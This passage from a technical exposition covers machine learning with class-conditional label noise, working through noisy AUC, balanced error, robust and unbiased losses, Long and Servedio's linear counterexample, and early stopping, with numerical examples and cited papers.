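Bakshi and Maity checked this on simulated data with a student that gives the two noisy classes equal total weight. When the classes were equally common and there were 2,500 training examples, it did as well as a student trained on clean labels. When 35% of examples were positive, it remained worse even with large samples. They also point out that nobody can verify from the noisy labels alone that the classes are equally common. Avoiding the impossibility result requires more information, such as the flip rates or the knowledge that some examples are completely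 clear-cut.

### Measuring a ranking with noisy labels

A trained student needs testing, and often the only labels available for the test are as noisy as those it trained on. The AUC on noisy labels is the probability that a random example marked positive scores above a random example marked negative. In their 2015 paper, Menon and colleagues prove that it is a linear function of the AUC on clean labels:

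noisy AUC = (1 − α − β) · clean AUC + (α + β)/2.

The letters α and β do not stand for the flip rates. They are contamination parameters: α is the share of true negatives among the examples marked positive, and β is the share of true positives among the examples marked negative. They depend on the flip rates and on the class proportions:

α = (1 − π)ρ− / π̃ and β = πρ+ / (1 − π̃).

For example, take 100 true positives and 100 true negatives, with flip rates of 0.4 and 0.1 respectively. The supervisor marks 70 examples positive, of which 10 are really negative, so α is 1/7, or about 0.14. It marks 130 negative, of which 40 are really positive, so β is 4/13, or about 0.31. So α differs from the 0.1 flip rate for negatives, and β differs from the 0.4 flip rate for positives.

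Menon and colleagues derive the AUC formula by writing the AUC as an average of error rates over many cutoffs, but counting pairs gives the same formula. With 70 examples marked positive and 130 marked negative, there are 70 × 130 = 9,100 pairs with one of each. Suppose the student's clean AUC is 0.90.

| Truth about the example marked positive | Truth about the example marked negative | Pairs | Chance that the first scores higher |
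|---|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | 5,400 | 0.90 |
| positive | positive | 2,400 | 0.50 |
| negative | negative | 900 | 0.50 |
| negative | positive | 400 | 0.10 |

The first example scores higher in an expected 6,550 of the 9,100 pairs, so the noisy AUC is about 0.72. (Using the flip rates in place of α and β in the formula would give 0.70.) This calculation also needs independence, because it assumes that the 60 positives the supervisor recognised score like positives in general. If the supervisor had recognised only the easy ones, and the student also scored those highest, the figure in the first row would have to be above 0.90.

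Noisy AUC can be used to select the best ranker because it is linear in clean AUC, with slope 1 − α − β. This slope equals J · π(1 − π) / (π̃(1 − π̃)), which is positive whenever J is. The student with the higher clean AUC therefore also has the higher noisy AUC, and comparing students doesn't require knowing the flip rates. In the example above, a second student with a clean AUC of 0.85 would have a noisy AUC of 0.69. The gap between the two students shrinks from 0.05 to less than 0.03, so detecting it takes a larger test set.

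The noisy AUC is a poor measure of the ranking's absolute quality. Under these flip rates, even a student that ranks every positive above every negative has a noisy AUC of only 0.77. The noisy AUC also changes with the mix of classes. If a tenth of the examples are positive, the student with a clean AUC of 0.90 has a noisy AUC of 0.64, although neither the student nor the supervisor has changed. Someone comparing noisy AUCs from two different test sets could easily mistake the better student for the worse one.

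*Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) illustrates the order-preserving property with 100 simulated rankers, made by adding increasing amounts of noise to a perfect one. With 10% label noise, a plot of each ranker's noisy AUC loss against its clean AUC loss showed the points along a rising line. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) supports the same conclusion for training, where a student can aim for a high noisy AUC without knowing how contaminated the two groups are.

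Menon and colleagues also tested how well students that ignore label noise rank examples. They flipped training labels at random, trained small neural networks on the result and measured the AUC on clean test labels, averaging over 100 rounds of flipping. Flipping at rates of ρ+ = 0.2 and ρ− = 0.4 increased the gap to a perfect AUC from 0.9 to 1.2 percentage points when the task was to tell handwritten 3s from 8s, with about 14,000 examples. On a spam-detection task with 4,601 examples, the gap grew from 2.5 to 4.9 points. The ranking worsened more on the smaller dataset, as one would expect if noise mainly increases the amount of data needed. Because the experimenters generated the noise themselves, these results test the mathematics and the training, but not whether real supervisors make class-conditional errors.

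AUC counts correctly ordered pairs, and a count doesn't change smoothly with the student's parameters, so training a student to maximise AUC directly requires a smooth substitute that penalises pairs in the wrong order. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) shows that the linear relation carries over exactly if the substitute is symmetric, meaning that the penalties for score differences z and −z add up to the same constant for every z. For other losses, including the logistic loss, the noisy objective contains extra terms that vary with the student and can change which student comes out best. This is consistent with the argument from η̃, since a student flexible enough to learn η̃ exactly still gets the ranking right with log loss. A student that can only approximate η̃ may learn a different ranking from noisy labels than it would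 from clean ones.

### Balanced error

Balanced error is the average of the error rate on positives and the error rate on negatives. It obeys the same relation as the AUC, except that it applies to a classifier with a fixed cutoff:

noisy balanced error = (1 − α − β) · clean balanced error + (α + β)/2.

To see why, take the examples marked negative. A share 1 − β of them are truly negative, and the classifier calls these positive at its clean false positive rate, FPR. The rest are truly positive, and it calls those positive at the rate 1 − FNR, where FNR is its clean false negative rate. The apparent false positive rate is therefore (1 − β)FPR + β(1 − FNR). By the same reasoning, the apparent false negative rate is (1 − α)FNR + α(1 − FPR). The average of these two apparent rates simplifies to the formula above. For symmetric noise, Angluin and Laird's q + d(1 − 2q) has the same form, with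 ordinary error in place of balanced error. When the flip rates differ, ranking classifiers on noisy labels can give the wrong order by ordinary error but still gives the right order by balanced error.

The classifier with the lowest balanced error cuts η at π, the true share of positives. Since η̃ = ρ− + Jη, the matching cut on η̃ is at ρ− + Jπ, which equals π̃, the share of positives among the noisy labels. So a student can find this boundary by counting noisy labels. In the earlier puzzle, where a fifth of the labels were positive and the flip rates were unknown, cutting η̃ at 0.2 gives the lowest balanced error in both situations.

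Menon and colleagues prove that balanced error is unique in two senses, both of which require the property to hold for every amount of contamination:

- Among measures of error whose best classifier is a single cut on the probabilities, balanced error is the only one for which the noisy cut can depend on π̃ alone.
- Among weighted sums of the false positive and false negative rates, only sums with equal weights have a noisy value that is a linear function of the clean one.

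If the noise is known to be of a restricted kind, other measures also have this property. For example, under symmetric noise, the best threshold for ordinary error stays at one half whatever q is.

This uniqueness is one reason balanced error is convenient, but it doesn't make balanced error the right goal. When a fifth of examples are positive, the balanced cut accepts anything with more than a 20% chance of being positive. That may suit a medical screening test, but it would be a bad rule for a program that publishes every answer it calls correct, and the noisy labels alone are not enough to find a better one.

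### Learning from positive and unlabelled examples

The disease register described earlier never lists a healthy person as ill, so ρ− = 0. If its noise is class-conditional, the line passes through the origin:

η̃(x) = (1 − ρ+) · η(x).

The scores now preserve ratios as well as order, so a person with twice the score of another is twice as likely to be ill. The decision boundary, however, is badly off. If the register misses 70% of cases, someone who is certain to be ill gets a score of 0.3, so a student with the usual cutoff of 0.5 classifies nobody as ill. The correct cutoff is half of 1 − ρ+, which is 0.15 here.

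The AUC on the register's labels can still be close to the clean AUC. Suppose 100 people in 1,000 are ill and the register lists 30 of them. The 970 unlisted people include 70 who are ill, so β is about 0.07 and α is zero. A student with a clean AUC of 0.90 then has an AUC of 0.87 on the register's labels. Although the register misses most cases, about 93% of unlisted people are healthy, so most comparisons between a listed and an unlisted person are still between an ill person and a healthy one.

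In this setting, one can also choose a cutoff without knowing ρ+. The share of listed patients that a classifier calls ill is an unbiased estimate of its recall, the share of all ill people that it catches. Lee and Liu proposed squaring the recall and dividing by the share of all people the classifier calls ill, which anyone can count. The result is proportional to the classifier's precision multiplied by its recall, and Menon and colleagues show that it has the same value on the register's labels as on clean ones. Maximising it gives a sensible compromise between missing cases and raising false alarms, though not necessarily the fewest errors.

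Researchers often collect such data in another way. They take a group of known patients from one place and a random sample of the population from another, in whatever proportion is convenient. Menon and colleagues point out that this is generally not class-conditional noise, because the share of examples labelled positive is the researchers' choice. The ranking survives all the same, with a curve in place of the line:

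η̃ = π̃η / (π(1 − π̃) + π̃η).

If the two groups are the same size and a tenth of the population is ill, a person with a 10% chance of being ill gets a score of 0.5, and one with a 50% chance gets 0.83. Both this student and the one trained on the register rank people correctly, but with a cutoff of 0.5, this one calls far too many people ill and the other calls too few.

### More than two classes

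With several classes, the noisy probability of each class is a weighted sum of all the clean ones. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) writes it as

P(Ỹ = j | x) = Σₖ Tₖⱼ · P(Y = k | x),

where Tₖⱼ is the probability that the supervisor gives label j to an example of class k. Independence again allows T to be the same table for every input.

Suppose an animal in a photograph is a lynx with probability 0.5, a cat with probability 0.3 and a fox with probability 0.2. The supervisor labels 40% of lynxes "cat" and makes no other mistakes. The noisy probability of "lynx" is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, that of "cat" is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5, and that of "fox" is still 0.2. The most likely class has changed from lynx to cat, even though the noise is class-conditional and the supervisor labels most examples of every class correctly.

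With two classes, a change in the top class is just a shift in the decision boundary, but with three, the ranking of examples can also fail. Take a second photograph with probabilities of 0.1 for lynx, 0.4 for cat and 0.5 for fox. It is more likely than the first photograph to show a cat (0.4 against 0.3), but its noisy probability for "cat" is 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.44, below the first photograph's 0.5. A student ranking the two photographs by "cat" would therefore put them in the wrong order. Its ranking for "lynx" would still be right, because the noisy probability of "lynx" is 0.6 times the clean one.

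In the two-class case, every false "positive" comes from the negative class, so η alone determines how many there are. With three classes, the number of false "cat" labels depends on whether the animals that aren't cats are lynxes or foxes. Two photographs that are equally likely to show a cat can differ in how likely they are to show a lynx rather than a fox.

The two-class result extends to noise that removes this difference. Suppose that for each label j, the supervisor wrongly gives that label at a single rate rⱼ to examples of every other class. Then

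P(Ỹ = j | x) = rⱼ + (1 − Σᵢ rᵢ) · P(Y = j | x),

which is again an increasing line as long as the rates sum to less than one. Rankings for every class survive, although the most likely class may still change if some labels attract more errors than others. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* treats this pattern under the name "asymmetric uniform off-diagonal" noise.

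If all the rates rⱼ are equal, the noise is symmetric and the most likely class survives too. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) calls noise "class-preserving" when the top class stays the same at every input, and notes that symmetric noise with c classes is class-preserving at any error rate below (c − 1)/c. With ten classes, that limit is 90%. At an error rate of 80%, the supervisor still gives a clear-cut example its correct label 20% of the time and each of the nine wrong labels about 9% of the time.

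## What the loss, the model and the data must provide

The algebra for η̃ applies to a student that has learned the noisy probabilities exactly. To learn them, a student needs a loss that is lowest when it outputs the true probabilities of the labels it sees, a model that can produce η̃, and enough examples for the errors to average out. If the model is too simple, even a little symmetric noise can ruin both the boundary and the ranking, and more data doesn't help. All the noise in this section is class-conditional.

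### Log loss and squared loss

Take all the examples with the same input x, and let v = η̃(x) be the share of them that carry a positive label. The student has to give them all the same output, u. Its expected log loss is

−v ln u − (1 − v) ln(1 − u).

The slope of this expression in u is (u − v)/(u(1 − u)), which is negative when u is below v and positive when u is above it, so the loss is lowest at u = v. For squared loss the expected value is

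v(1 − u)² + (1 − v)u² = (u − v)² + v(1 − v).

The last term does not depend on u, so the best output is again v. Neither calculation uses the clean label. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, call a loss strictly proper when the true probability is the only output that minimises it. For a student that ignores the noise, the true probability in this definition is the probability of the noisy label.

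Absolute error, |Ỹ − u|, is not proper. Its expected value is v + (1 − 2v)u, which is linear in u, so the best output is 0 when v is below one half and 1 when v is above. Under flip rates of 0.4 and 0.1, the examples in the earlier table with clean probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 had noisy probabilities of 0.55, 0.45 and 0.25. A student trained with absolute error would output 1, 0 and 0. The second and third examples would get the same score, so no cutoff could separate them. The hinge loss used in support vector machines has the same defect, according to a comparison of eight losses by Charoenphakdee and colleagues.

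Many models output an unrestricted score z instead of a probability. The logistic loss is log loss written in terms of z, and its best score is ln(η̃/(1 − η̃)). This score rises with η̃, so it puts examples in the same order as the probabilities. Menon and colleagues note that the exponential loss of AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple rules into a weighted vote, also has a best score that rises strictly with the probability.

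### When the model is too simple

These calculations choose the best output for each input separately. A model with few parameters can't do that, because changing its output for one input changes its output for others.

A model that can express η may still be unable to express η̃. Suppose η(x) is a logistic curve that rises from 0 to 1 with a single feature x, so logistic regression can match it exactly. If positives flip at a rate of 0.4 and negatives at 0.1, η̃ levels off at 0.1 and 0.6, and logistic regression can no longer match it. With one feature, this does little harm to the ranking because the fitted curve still rises. With two features, the misfit can change their relative weights, which changes the ranking.

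*Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2010) gives a negative result for losses of the form φ(z), where z is the student's score multiplied by +1 or −1 according to the label, so that a large z means "confidently right". The function φ must be smooth, convex and never increasing, slope downwards at zero, and approach zero as z grows. Long and Servedio call such a function a convex potential. The logistic and exponential losses both qualify. For every convex potential and every symmetric flip rate between 0 and 1/2, they construct a data set that a linear model can classify perfectly, but on which the linear model that minimises the noisy loss gets half the examples wrong.

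The data set has three distinct points, all truly positive:

- a "large margin" example at (1, 0), with a quarter of the weight;
- a "puller" at (γ, 5γ), with another quarter;
- a "penalizer" at (γ, −γ), with the remaining half.

γ is small, and its value depends on the loss and the flip rate. The model's score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with no constant term. Any model with w₁ > 0 and w₂ = 0 gets all three points right.

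With clean labels, the student can make w₁ very large, so that even the points with a first coordinate of γ get a confident positive score. Noise makes this expensive. Take the logistic loss with γ = 0.02 and q = 0.1. If w₂ = 0, giving the puller and the penalizer their correct noisy probability of 0.9 requires a w₁ of about 110. The large-margin example then has a score of 110, and each time its label is flipped, the student incurs a loss of 110. It is cheaper to keep w₁ small and raise w₂, which helps the puller five times as much as it hurts each penalizer. The minimum is at about w₁ = 2.45 and w₂ = 9.27:

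| Example | Share of the data | Noisy probability η̃ | Output of the best linear student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large margin (1, 0) | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.92 |
| Puller (0.02, 0.10) | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| Penalizer (0.02, −0.02) | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.47 |

The student scores the penalizers just below one half, so it misclassifies half the data. This solution minimizes the expected loss, so more examples would only bring the student closer to it.

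All three points are positive, so the example has no ranking to get wrong, and van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) observe in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* that a constant term in the model would solve it trivially. Adding the mirror image of each point through the origin, labelled negative, removes both limitations. Each mirror image contributes the same loss as its original, and by symmetry the best constant term is zero, so the best weights stay the same. The penalizers score −0.14 and their negative mirror images score +0.14. The student's AUC is 0.75, although a linear model with w₂ = 0 would score 1. The noise here is symmetric at only 10%, the loss is proper and the data are unlimited, so only the premise about the model fails.

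Long and Servedio also prove that two common safeguards, stopping training early and capping the sum of the absolute weights, don't help in general. The student can still get half the examples wrong with early stopping, and arbitrarily close to half wrong with the cap.

Mansour and colleagues attribute the theorem's negative result to the linear model, whereas many later papers summarised it as "noise defeats convex losses". They extend the result to proper losses that treat the two classes differently, so switching to another loss in that family does not help. They also prove that a boosting algorithm of the kind Long and Servedio studied learns the best predictor on the same data, at any noise level below one half, if it can build decision trees or other richer models. The title of the 2023 conference version, *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters Irrespective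 of Model Choice*, is a direct reply to Long and Servedio. Long and Servedio had already explained why a richer model helps. A student with an unrestricted model could give every example the same low confidence, so every flipped label would add the same small loss. In the example above, the student would output 0.9 everywhere.

This is reassuring for the claim about rankings when the student is a large neural network, and worrying when it is a small classifier trained on a few fixed features. The construction is a worst case, though, so it proves that a linear student can fail without estimating how often that happens.

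### Squared loss in a linear model

Squared loss is not a convex potential, because it rises again when a score is too confidently right. In a linear model it has a useful property that the logistic loss lacks. Fitting by squared loss is a projection: it finds the function in the model class that is closest, on average, to the target. Projection preserves sums and multiples, and if the model has a constant term, it leaves constants unchanged. Since η̃ = ρ− + Jη, where J is again 1 − ρ+ − ρ−,

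best fit to η̃ = ρ− + J · (best fit to η).

So with unlimited data, a linear student trained by squared loss on noisy labels ranks examples exactly as it would if trained on clean labels, even if it can express neither η nor η̃. Van Rooyen and colleagues credit Manwani and Sastry with the version of this result for classification under symmetric noise. The argument above holds for any class-conditional noise with J above zero.

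This guarantees that the noise does no damage, but the student can still be poor. On the six-point data set, a student trained with squared loss misclassifies the penalizers even when the labels are clean, and its AUC is 0.75 with or without noise.

### The unhinged loss and its relatives

Van Rooyen and colleagues looked for a convex loss that is robust to symmetric label noise in any model class. For a score of z, the loss they found is 1 − z if the label is positive and 1 + z if it is negative. They call it the unhinged loss because it is the hinge loss without the floor at zero.

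The two charges always add up to 2, and this is why it works. Let ℓ be the loss on the clean label and C the constant sum, so that the loss on the flipped label is C − ℓ. The expected loss on the noisy label is then

(1 − q)ℓ + q(C − ℓ) = qC + (1 − 2q)ℓ.

This is Angluin and Laird's formula for disagreements, with a general loss replacing the error count. Every student's noisy loss is the same increasing function of its clean loss, so the best student in any class remains the best. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that symmetric noise can reorder some pair of students unless the loss has the constant sum, and that the unhinged loss is the only convex loss that has it, up to scaling and added constants.

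Because the unhinged loss, 1 − z, has no lower limit, the student's weights need a cap and Long and Servedio's theorem does not apply. With 10% flips, the large-margin example has an average loss of 0.9(1 − z) + 0.1(1 + z) = 1 − 0.8z, so the gain from its correct labels always outweighs the penalty from its flipped ones. The best linear student compares an input with the average positive and the average negative example. In 125 trials on Long and Servedio's three points (with γ = 1/2 and 800 training examples), this student made no errors at a flip rate of 40%, while a student trained with the hinge loss had an average error of 42%. At a flip rate of 49%, the unhinged student's average error was 34%.

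Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, replied with another three-point data set, on which the unhinged loss misclassifies half the examples even when every label is correct. The guarantee still holds there, since both error rates are one half. They also report that the loss has given reasonable accuracy on natural data. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that a strong enough penalty on the squared weights brings the minimiser of any twice-differentiable convex potential close to the unhinged solution. An ordinary loss with this penalty therefore gives nearly the same student, with both its robustness and its weakness.

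The unhinged loss has a further drawback for ranking. If the model is flexible and its scores must lie between −B and B, the best score is B wherever η̃ exceeds one half and −B everywhere else. The student then learns whether η̃ exceeds one half, but not how to rank examples that fall on the same side. The loss can therefore be the wrong choice for a flexible model, even if it protects a simple one from label noise.

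Unequal flip rates also break the guarantee. The expected noisy loss is 1 − (1 − 2ρ+)z on a true positive and 1 + (1 − 2ρ−)z on a true negative. If ρ+ is 0.4 and ρ− is 0.1, the slopes have magnitudes 0.2 and 0.8, so each negative counts four times as much as each positive. In *An Average Classification Algorithm*, van Rooyen and colleagues conclude that no non-trivial loss preserves the order of students for every pair of flip rates if one simply averages the loss over all examples.

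Charoenphakdee and colleagues avoid this by averaging a constant-sum loss separately over the examples marked positive and those marked negative, then taking the mean of the two averages. The noisy result is then a linear function of the clean one with slope 1 − α − β, where α and β are the contamination parameters from the previous section. The same holds for a constant-sum loss on the difference between two examples' scores, which is the AUC version described earlier. Both results apply to restricted models as well as flexible ones. The pairwise version targets the order of examples directly, so it keeps the ranking that the single-example version discards. Optimisation is harder, however, because a constant-sum loss that never goes below zero cannot be convex.

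Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, extend the condition to k classes by requiring the losses for all k possible labels to add up to a constant, C. Absolute error meets this requirement. If u is the probability the network gives to the label, the loss is 2 − 2u, and the sum over labels is 2k − 2. Log loss and squared loss do not meet it. When every wrong label is equally likely, a constant-sum loss has the same minimiser on noisy labels as on clean ones at any error rate below (k − 1)/k. For class-conditional noise in general, the clean loss must also be able to reach zero, the loss for a wrong label must never exceed C/(k − 1), and each class must receive its correct label more often than any particular wrong one. With two classes, the last condition means that both flip rates are below one half, the same condition that preserves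 the boundary when the input determines the class.

| Loss | Model | Noise | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log or squared | can express η̃ | class-conditional, J > 0 | true ranking |
| Squared | linear, with a constant term | class-conditional, J > 0 | same ranking as with clean labels |
| Logistic or exponential | linear | symmetric, any rate above zero | nothing; accuracy can fall to chance |
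| Unhinged | any, with bounded scores | symmetric | same classifier as with clean labels |
| Absolute error, k classes | any | uniform, below (k − 1)/k | same classifier as with clean labels |
| Constant-sum, on pairs | any | class-conditional, J > 0 | same minimiser of the pairwise loss as with clean labels |

Every row assumes unlimited data. "Same as with clean labels" can still mean poor, as Long and Servedio's reply shows.

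### How much data it takes

Since the noisy probabilities of two examples differ by only J times as much as the clean ones, the student needs more labels to tell them apart. Suppose it needs to tell a group of answers that are right 70% of the time from a group that are right 50% of the time. The gap in the noisy labels is 0.2J. With n labels per group, chance variation gives the observed gap a standard error of at most √(0.5/n). For the true gap to be twice that, n must be 2/(0.2J)², or 50/J²:

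| ρ+ | ρ− | J | Labels needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1,250 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 125,000 |

The increase is modest for a mediocre supervisor and very large for one that is barely better than chance. For symmetric noise, J is 1 − 2q, so the growth is the same as in Angluin and Laird's bound.

Menon and colleagues prove a guarantee for students that have learned η̃ only approximately. Let r be the student's excess log loss on noisy labels, meaning its expected loss minus that of a student that outputs η̃ exactly. In terms of the flip rates and the true share of positives π, their bound becomes

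shortfall in clean AUC ≤ √(r/2) / (J · π(1 − π)).

The shortfall is measured from the best possible AUC. If the classes are equally common and r is 0.001, the bound is 0.09 for clean labels, 0.18 for J = 0.5 and 0.89 for J = 0.1, which is too loose to be useful. To keep the same guarantee when J halves, the student must cut its excess loss to a quarter. The bound is also looser when positives are rare, and is nearly three times as large with π = 0.1 as with π = 0.5.

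A student's ranking can be far better than this bound guarantees, partly because errors in estimating η̃ reduce the AUC only when they put a pair in the wrong order.

In 2017, David Rolnick and colleagues tested how far enough data can compensate for label noise. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one, and the networks still classified more than 90% of test digits correctly. If the random labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, each image gets its correct label about 10.9% of the time and each wrong one about 9.9% of the time. This lead of about one percentage point holds for every digit, and a network with enough examples can detect it. They found that training with this much noise took significantly more data.

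### Networks that fit every label

A flexible model meets the requirement that the linear student failed, but it can also memorize the noisy labels. The proof that log loss leads to η̃ averages over many labels for the same input. In a real training set, most inputs appear only once, and log loss on such an input is lowest when the student outputs its single label, 0 or 1. A network with enough capacity can do this for every example at once.

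In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Zhang and colleagues showed that several kinds of network can easily fit random labels for two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This account of the experiment comes from *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026). CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes. Random labels teach a network nothing about new images, so its accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images can only be about 10%, however well it fits the training set.

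When the labels are noisy but informative, a student that fits all of them loses the benefit of averaging. Suppose every example is clear-cut and the flip rates are 0.4 for positives and 0.1 for negatives. A student that reproduces its training labels scores 40% of the positives in its training set as certain negatives. Its AUC on the training examples, measured against the clean labels, is 0.75, the same as the supervisor's.

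A student's AUC on new examples depends on how the model interpolates between training examples. A student that copies the label of the most similar training example also has an AUC of 0.75 on new examples, however large the training set. A student that averages the labels of the 25 most similar examples has an AUC above 0.999, as long as those neighbours all have the same true class. Networks fall somewhere between these two, and the mathematics of proper losses does not determine where.

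Ghosh and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with 60% of the labels wrong and the errors spread evenly. This noise leaves the top class unchanged, so a network that had learned the noisy probabilities would classify as well as before. But the noise cut accuracy from 99.4% to 58.9% with log loss, compared with 99.2% to 98.0% with absolute error and 99.2% to 97.7% with squared error. Squared error is proper too, so properness can't explain the large drop. Ghosh and colleagues point to log loss being unbounded. A confident output that contradicts one flipped label can incur an arbitrarily large loss, so training pushes the network strongly to fit that label. However, on a collection of news stories with the same noise, squared error did worse than log loss, at 40.8% accuracy against 46.7%, so a bounded loss doesn't reliably prevent the harm.

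Lemire Paquin and colleagues compared ten losses on harder image sets, including α-MAE, their own blend of absolute error with a several-class unhinged loss. These are some of their accuracies on clean test images, in per cent, with errors spread evenly over the wrong classes:

| Loss | CIFAR-10, clean | 40% wrong | 80% wrong | CIFAR-100, clean | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 93.5 | 69.7 | 32.6 | 77.3 | 47.8 |
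| Absolute error | 88.8 | 84.3 | 47.9 | 16.7 | 7.3 |
| α-MAE | 92.6 | 88.2 | 62.1 | 74.0 | 65.9 |

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, absolute error fails even with clean labels. Its gradient nearly vanishes for examples that the network gets badly wrong, which protects the network from flipped labels but also keeps it from learning hard examples. The blend avoids most of this problem, but its advantage depends on the kind of noise. When 40% of CIFAR-100 labels were flipped to similar classes, log loss scored 45.5% and α-MAE 42.0%. The constant-sum guarantee does not cover that case unless the clean loss can reach zero. All these figures measure how often the network's top class is right, so they are weak evidence about its ranking.

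### Why stopping early helps

Before a network fits every label, it usually reaches a good approximation of η̃. Suppose 400 of a thousand similar positive images carry the wrong label. At each training step, log loss pushes each image's score in proportion to the image's label minus its current output. Because the images are similar, a weight change that raises one score raises them all, so the pushes largely add up. They sum to zero when the shared output reaches 0.6, the average of the labels, which is also η̃ for these images.

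What remains are pushes in opposite directions, up for the 600 and down for the 400. To follow them, the network has to use details that distinguish one image from another, such as a stray pixel. Few images share any one of those details, so this learning is slower. A student that stops before it gets far has the averages without the individual errors. (Early stopping did nothing for Long and Servedio's linear student because its trouble lay in the averages themselves.)

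The argument assumes that the label errors can't be predicted from the images. If the mislabeled images had something visible in common, the student would learn that pattern along with the true ones, and there would be no natural point to stop training before it fit the errors.

Deciding when to stop training doesn't require clean labels. Log loss on held-out noisy labels is lowest, in expectation, for a student that outputs η̃. It falls while the student is learning the average noisy label for each input, and rises once the student starts fitting individual label errors with growing confidence. Noisy AUC on the held-out set can be used the same way for ranking, because it rises and falls with clean AUC.

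The number of passes over the data also matters. Lemire Paquin and colleagues trained their networks from scratch for 120 passes on CIFAR-10 and 200 on CIFAR-100, which gave the networks many opportunities to fit each label. In a single pass over independent examples, every label is new to the student, so each gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected noisy loss, which η̃ minimises. Fine-tuning a large pretrained model for one or two passes is closer to the single-pass case, so the accuracies in the table are a poor guide to how much random label errors would reduce accuracy there.

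## Correcting for the flip rates and estimating them

A student that has learned the noisy class probability η̃ can rank examples without knowing the flip rates. Anyone who needs true probabilities, or has to decide which answers to accept, must also undo the noise. If η̃ and the rates are exact, this takes one line of arithmetic:

η(x) = (η̃(x) − ρ−) / J,

where J is again 1 − ρ+ − ρ−. With flip rates of 0.4 and 0.1, a score of 0.45 becomes 0.35/0.5 = 0.7.

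In practice, a student only approximates η̃, and dividing by J magnifies its errors. η̃ can also be harder to learn than η, since logistic regression may be able to match η exactly but not η̃. Correcting the training loss makes η the target instead. Both corrections require the flip rates, and obtaining those is harder than applying the formulas.

### The unbiased loss

Natarajan and colleagues construct a loss on the noisy label whose average over the supervisor's errors equals the ordinary loss on the clean label. For a given output of the student, let ℓ₁ be the ordinary loss if the label is positive and ℓ₀ the loss if it is negative. The corrected loss is

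- ((1 − ρ−)ℓ₁ − ρ+ℓ₀) / J for an example marked positive;
- ((1 − ρ+)ℓ₀ − ρ−ℓ₁) / J for an example marked negative.

Take a true positive. The supervisor marks it positive with probability 1 − ρ+ and negative with probability ρ+, so its expected corrected loss is

[(1 − ρ+)(1 − ρ−)ℓ₁ − (1 − ρ+)ρ+ℓ₀ + ρ+(1 − ρ+)ℓ₀ − ρ+ρ−ℓ₁] / J.

The two ℓ₀ terms cancel. The coefficient of ℓ₁ is (1 − ρ+)(1 − ρ−) − ρ+ρ−, which simplifies to J, so the expression equals ℓ₁. The same steps give ℓ₀ for a true negative. The proof uses the same two rates for every input, so it depends on the independence condition.

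With flip rates of 0.4 for true positives and 0.1 for true negatives, the corrected loss is 1.8ℓ₁ − 0.8ℓ₀ for a positive mark and 1.2ℓ₀ − 0.2ℓ₁ for a negative one. Suppose the student gives a true positive a probability of 0.9. Under log loss, ℓ₁ is 0.105 and ℓ₀ is 2.303, so the corrected loss is −1.65 for a positive mark and 2.74 for a negative one. The supervisor marks a true positive as positive 60% of the time, so the expected corrected loss is 0.6 × (−1.65) + 0.4 × 2.74 = 0.105, which equals the clean loss.

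This holds for every possible output, so it holds for every student. With unlimited data, corrected training therefore selects the same student from any model class as clean labels would. Correction with the true rate works even for the linear student in Long and Servedio's construction, where ordinary training left that student at chance.

### What the correction costs

The loss of −1.65 is a reward, and it has no limit. For logistic loss, the correction adds a linear term in the student's score z, −0.8z for a positive mark and +0.2z for a negative one. A linear term has no curvature, so the loss stays convex and a linear student is as easy to train as before. Natarajan and colleagues prove that squared loss also stays convex, while hinge loss does not. But a flexible network can keep raising the scores of all training examples marked positive and lowering the scores of all those marked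 negative, which makes its training loss fall without limit. The expected loss cannot fall this way. The training loss can because, in a finite sample, each input has a single mark, so no opposite mark on the same input offsets the reward.

The corrected loss also varies more. The gap between the losses for a positive and a negative mark is 1/J times the uncorrected gap. In the example, the standard deviation for a single true positive rises from 1.08 to 2.15, so an average over such examples needs four times as many to be equally precise. *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2018) extends the method to any corruption of the labels that a linear map can undo, including missing labels and labels that list several candidate classes. The paper's error bound grows with the largest absolute value of the corrected loss. If the loss counts errors, that value is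 1 for clean labels and 1.8 for flip rates of 0.4 and 0.1, so the same guarantee requires 3.2 times as much data.

Someone with labels from several supervisors can use such bounds to decide how much to trust each. Scott and Zhang (2019), in *Learning from Multiple Corrupted Sources, with Application to Learning from Label Proportions*, correct each supervisor's labels separately and then weight them by

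n · (J / (1 + |ρ+ − ρ−|))²,

where n is the number of labels from that supervisor. They consider ten sets of 100 labels, nine with flip rates of 0.01 and one with flip rates of 0.49. Equal weights make the error bound about 15 times as large as the best weights do, because the correction multiplies the random variation in the useless tenth set by 50.

### Weighting the errors

Applying the unbiased formula to a loss that just counts errors leads to a simpler method. With flip rates of 0.4 and 0.1, the corrected losses are:

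| | Student says positive | Student says negative |
|---|---|---|
| Marked positive | −0.8 | 1.8 |
| Marked negative | 1.2 | −0.2 |

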